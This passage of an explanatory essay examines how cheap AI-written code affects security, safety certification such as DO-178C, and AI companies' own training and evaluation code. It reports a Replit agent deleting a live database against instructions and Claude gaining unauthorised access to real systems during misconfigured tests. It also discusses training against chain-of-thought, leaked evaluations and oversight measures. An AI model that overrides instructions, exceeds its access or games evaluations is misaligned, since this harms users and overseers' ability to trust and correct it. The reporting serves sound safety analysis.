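Large vendors and their customers are best placed to benefit, because the vendors can pay people to confirm what AI finds and can send a fix to everyone at once. In the WordPress case, Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) says that the company's paying customers got firewall protection on the day of the fix, while users of its free version got it on 16 August, 30 days later. Some widely used open-source projects get help too. In May the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant-funded security team to work on the packages around the language.

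Less prominent projects can lose their maintainers. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, a library that programs use to encrypt their connections, will stop work on it in April 2027. Stenberg doubts that a new team will appear in time, and curl may have to drop support for Mbed TLS.

Owners of small private programs have the most to lose. Many of these programs used to be safe because they weren't worth attacking. Suppose a criminal could make $200 from the customer records in one restaurant's booking tool. If breaking in takes $500 of a skilled person's time, nobody bothers. If an AI can do it for $20, that restaurant and thousands like it become targets. This is a rebound effect among attackers, who also have latent demand. Nobody has measured how large it is, partly because owners of such tools may never notice a theft.

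A team that replaces a subscription with a homemade tool also takes over the seller's security work. The team of 20 that built its own screen recorder saved $3,400 over three years if maintenance took an hour a month. One more hour a month for security updates would cost $3,600 over the same period and turn the saving into a loss. Skipping the updates would preserve the saving, but it would expose both the team and the customers whose data it holds to a security risk that the customers never agreed to.

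AI could also help these owners. An agent can scan a small program and install updates every night for much less than a security consultant would charge, and a platform like Lovable can refuse to publish any app whose database has no access rules. Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not yet as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. Better models may close that gap, but the restaurant still needs someone to keep track of its booking tool.

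## What does it mean for safety-critical systems and for AI development?

A restaurant can put a booking tool online without anyone's approval, but an aircraft maker has to convince a regulator that its flight software is safe, and most of the cost goes into producing the evidence. Cheaper code saves the aircraft maker much less, so the rebound should be weaker.

### One line of code and its evidence

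Regulators in Europe and the United States accept DO-178C, a standard from 2011, as a way to show that aircraft software is safe. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains that a team first works out the worst a failure could do, which sets the program's level. The level determines how many objectives the team must meet. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, lists them:

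| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None on safety | 0 |

Synopsys, another toolmaker, divides the 71 objectives among ten processes. Design has 13 and coding has nine, most of which are checks on the code. Producing the source code is a single objective. The counts are only a rough guide to cost, because some objectives take far more work than others.

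Suppose a program controls thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing. They may open only if the pilot has selected them and the aircraft is on the ground, meaning that there is weight on the wheels or the wheels are spinning. The code takes one line:

`deploy = selected and (weight_on_wheels or wheels_spinning)`

Reviewers must confirm that the requirement is right, that the design meets it and that the line of code matches the design. Testers then run the compiled program. At level A, their tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes at least four tests here.

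| Selected | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Reversers open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The team also records which requirement each line and each test belongs to, so that anyone who changes the line knows what to recheck. For 30 of the 71 objectives, the person checking must be independent of the author. At level A, the team must also check any instructions that the compiler added without a counterpart in the source code. A coding agent that writes the line in a second shortens this whole process by perhaps a minute.

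### How much weaker is the rebound?

Suppose that writing code is 10 percent of the cost of a level A aircraft program and 60 percent of the cost of a phone app, and that an AI agent makes coding ten times cheaper. The aircraft program's cost falls by 9 percent and the app's by 54 percent. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, orders for aircraft programs grow by 15 percent, while orders for apps more than triple.

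Demand for flight software is probably less elastic than that. Airlines buy aircraft to carry passengers, and software is only part of the price, so a 9 percent saving on software barely changes how many aircraft they want. *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, by the consultancy AFuzion, reports that software costs more at higher DO-178C levels, which apply where a failure would do more harm. Cheaper code therefore saves proportionally more at the lower levels, and should produce more extra software there.

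This reasoning assumes that AI helps only with coding. If it also halved the other 90 percent of the aircraft program's cost, the total would fall by 54 percent, the same as for the app. So the savings depend heavily on whether regulators will accept evidence produced by AI.

### What regulators and industry accept

In September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that a tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output (EASA, 2026). Without such a check, EASA says, a company should qualify the tool before relying on its output, which means producing evidence that the tool is reliable enough for the risk involved. A company can therefore let an agent write code if it independently checks all of the code, but then it saves only the cost of writing.

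ELISA (2026), an industry project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, discussed the difficulty of qualifying language models at a London workshop in June. According to its slides, AI could write requirements for existing code and generate tests, but its output is probabilistic, and it may not be possible to estimate how many errors a model will miss. The presenters concluded that people must stay involved until the qualification standard changes. Another ELISA presentation lists new standards in progress, including a draft with an appendix on qualifying AI tools.

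Much of the regulators' work concerns AI that runs inside an aircraft, which is a different problem from AI that writes ordinary code. But the roadmap from the FAA, the American regulator, advises treating AI as a tool and assigning responsibility clearly, and that advice applies to both. EASA, the European regulator, warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough if the person's role isn't workable. A reviewer with three times as many changes to approve doesn't have a workable role.

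Researchers are trying to automate the evidence that code is safe as well as the code itself. Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, had language models write adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance, and evaluated the code with static checks, tests and simulation. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, argue that AI code accepted with minimal review cannot be certified under DO-178C or the equivalent standards for cars and industrial equipment. Their system uses formal verification to guide the AI's revisions, and the developer never has to read the formal models. They describe the result as a step toward certification.

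### Software that nobody certifies

Certified systems depend on software that their certification doesn't cover. On 21 July 2020, three TUI flights left Britain with wrong load sheets, which tell pilots how heavy the aircraft is. An upgraded reservation system had classed women with the title "Miss" as children, so it counted each as 35 kg instead of 69 kg. British accident investigators found that one Boeing 737 was over 1,200 kg heavier than its crew believed. The error made little difference to the thrust the aircraft needed, and nobody was hurt.

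Internal tools can do similar damage in health care. In autumn 2020, almost 16,000 positive Covid tests in England went missing from a national system because a process for combining laboratory files used an old spreadsheet format with too few rows. Contact tracers started late on those cases. In 2016, Britain's medicines regulator warned that a heart-risk calculator built into a widely used medical records system had given some patients the wrong score.

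These errors all happened before coding agents, so they don't show that AI makes such errors more common. But agents make these tools much easier to create. A nurse could now build a dose calculator in an afternoon. If it treated a weight in pounds as kilograms, it would recommend 2.2 times the correct dose. Medical device rules may cover the calculator, but regulators can't inspect it if they don't know it exists.

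Shared libraries are a partial exception, because certified products can openly include them. The main standard for medical software lets a manufacturer use outside components if it identifies each one, states what the component must do and monitors fault reports. The manufacturer can meet these requirements without learning whether a person or an AI wrote the latest version, or how carefully anyone reviewed it.

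Hospitals also depend on ordinary office computers, because a certified scanner is of little use if the staff can't see who has an appointment. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, and some hospitals postponed operations.

### Has AI-written code caused serious failures?

In the clearest documented incident, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025 despite an instruction to make no changes. The customer was the investor Jason Lemkin, and no lives were at risk. Replit's chief executive acknowledged the failure and promised to better separate test data from live data. *Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet, 2025) cites the incident as a reason to limit what agents may do without approval.

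People have blamed AI for larger failures on weaker evidence. After the November 2026 outages, Allen (2026) argued in *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related* that companies had replaced experienced developers with AI-written code. The operators' accounts don't support this. Hanna and Muldowney report in *Why is Everything Breaking?* that officials eventually blamed newly installed fibre-optic cable for the grounding of American flights. Amazon's October 2025 cloud failure came from a defect in automation, and Hall (2026) notes in *AI code quality* that the published cause was not AI-written code.

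Microsoft sells AI coding tools, so it has a reason to deny that they caused its outage, but it did name a specific cause, a faulty network fix. A bug in the fix froze servers only under a certain kind of load, and the fix was in use worldwide for over three months before that load occurred, according to *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026). Woodruff worries that this happened with code that people wrote and reviewed in the usual way.

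A survey by Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, seems to show far more AI failures. Undo questioned 300 engineering leaders at large American and British firms in July and August 2026. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81 percent had seen an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The leaders also said that 35 percent of AI-generated code went live before their engineers fully understood it.

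The 81 percent figure has no baseline. Suppose a firm has four incidents in six months, AI helped write a third of its changes, and those changes are no riskier than the rest. The chance that at least one incident involves AI is 1 − (2/3)^4, or about 80 percent. To learn whether AI adds risk, researchers would need to compare the failure rates of AI-written changes and similar human-written ones, but companies don't have to record who or what wrote the code behind an incident. The firms make what the survey calls mission-critical software, such as trading platforms, where a failure can be very expensive without injuring anyone.

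### Code that trains and tests models

AI companies have no equivalent of DO-178C for most of their own code, and cheaper code has led them to produce much more of it. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code contributions in September 2026, with engineers mostly directing and reviewing. In the second quarter, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

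Review became a bottleneck there too. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced a team of AI agents that comments on nearly every pull request, and the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. That would be useful, but the other two thirds would still have needed another check.

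Most software bugs eventually annoy someone who reports them, but a bug in training code may produce a model that seems to work, and a bug in evaluation code may produce a believable score. Suppose a company will not release a model that deletes files without permission in more than 2 percent of tests. The model does so in 40 of 1,000 tests, but 30 of those runs then crash, and the scoring script counts a crash as safe. The company sees a rate of 1 percent and releases the model. Every product built on it has the problem, and the model may write code for its successor.

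During training, a program called a reward function scores a model's behaviour, and the model learns to do more of what scores well. Developers read a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought (CoT), for signs of deception. They usually try to keep that reasoning out of the score, because the model could otherwise learn to write reasoning that only looks good. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8 percent of this reasoning to the reward function. The error affected three models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, before anyone noticed. An earlier, smaller error had also affected Opus 4.6.

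The problem came back with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A summary on the brokerage site Webull says that Anthropic found leaks in at least 2.7 percent of their training episodes and is aiming for less than 0.1 percent. A separate bug taught Mythos 5 some bad behaviours that it was only supposed to learn to flag. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a mechanism for excluding data from training failed repeatedly, so some evaluations leaked into the training data. A model that has seen a test in training may pass it without being any safer.

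Evaluations can also be set up incorrectly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Anthropic found one of these incidents, from January, only in August, after its first search had missed some of the transcripts.

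These errors were consequential and went unnoticed for months or across several models. But a person could have made any of them, so they are not evidence that AI-written code is worse.

### Can oversight keep pace?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists pull-request review among the measures meant to block harmful actions by AI inside the company, so overloaded reviewers would weaken a safety measure. The report's first threat model covers AI that causes harm deliberately. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that this threat model leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes, although the report discloses several such errors elsewhere.

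The main outside assessor is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report in May and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing.

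Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) reported in October that METR's researchers could now use Anthropic's internal systems much as employees do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

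Readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outside access did reveal a difference that Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic publicly said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while the private version of the same report said it was plausible that it had.

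There are good reasons for reassurance. Anthropic disclosed many of these errors itself. After the internet incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it now monitors most other internal use of its strongest agents. Companies can also release a model in stages, first to their own staff and then to a few customers, and stop if something goes wrong.

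Each of these checks has a gap. Staged release is good at catching faults that appear quickly, but the conditions that triggered Microsoft's bug took over three months to occur. Tests can miss problems that someone reading the code would notice. In a small trial, METR (2025) found that an agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review, though current models are much stronger. AI reviewers can be usefully critical. Anthropic had a Claude model review its August risk assessment, and the model called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". But a Claude reviewer may miss the same faults as the Claude model that wrote the code.

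Nobody has published how many errors per thousand changes reach an AI company's training and evaluation code, how long those errors last, or whether the rate changed as Claude took over writing the code. An assessor with employee-level access could trace a sample of past errors to the commits that introduced them, then record whether a person or an AI wrote each commit and how long anyone spent reviewing it.
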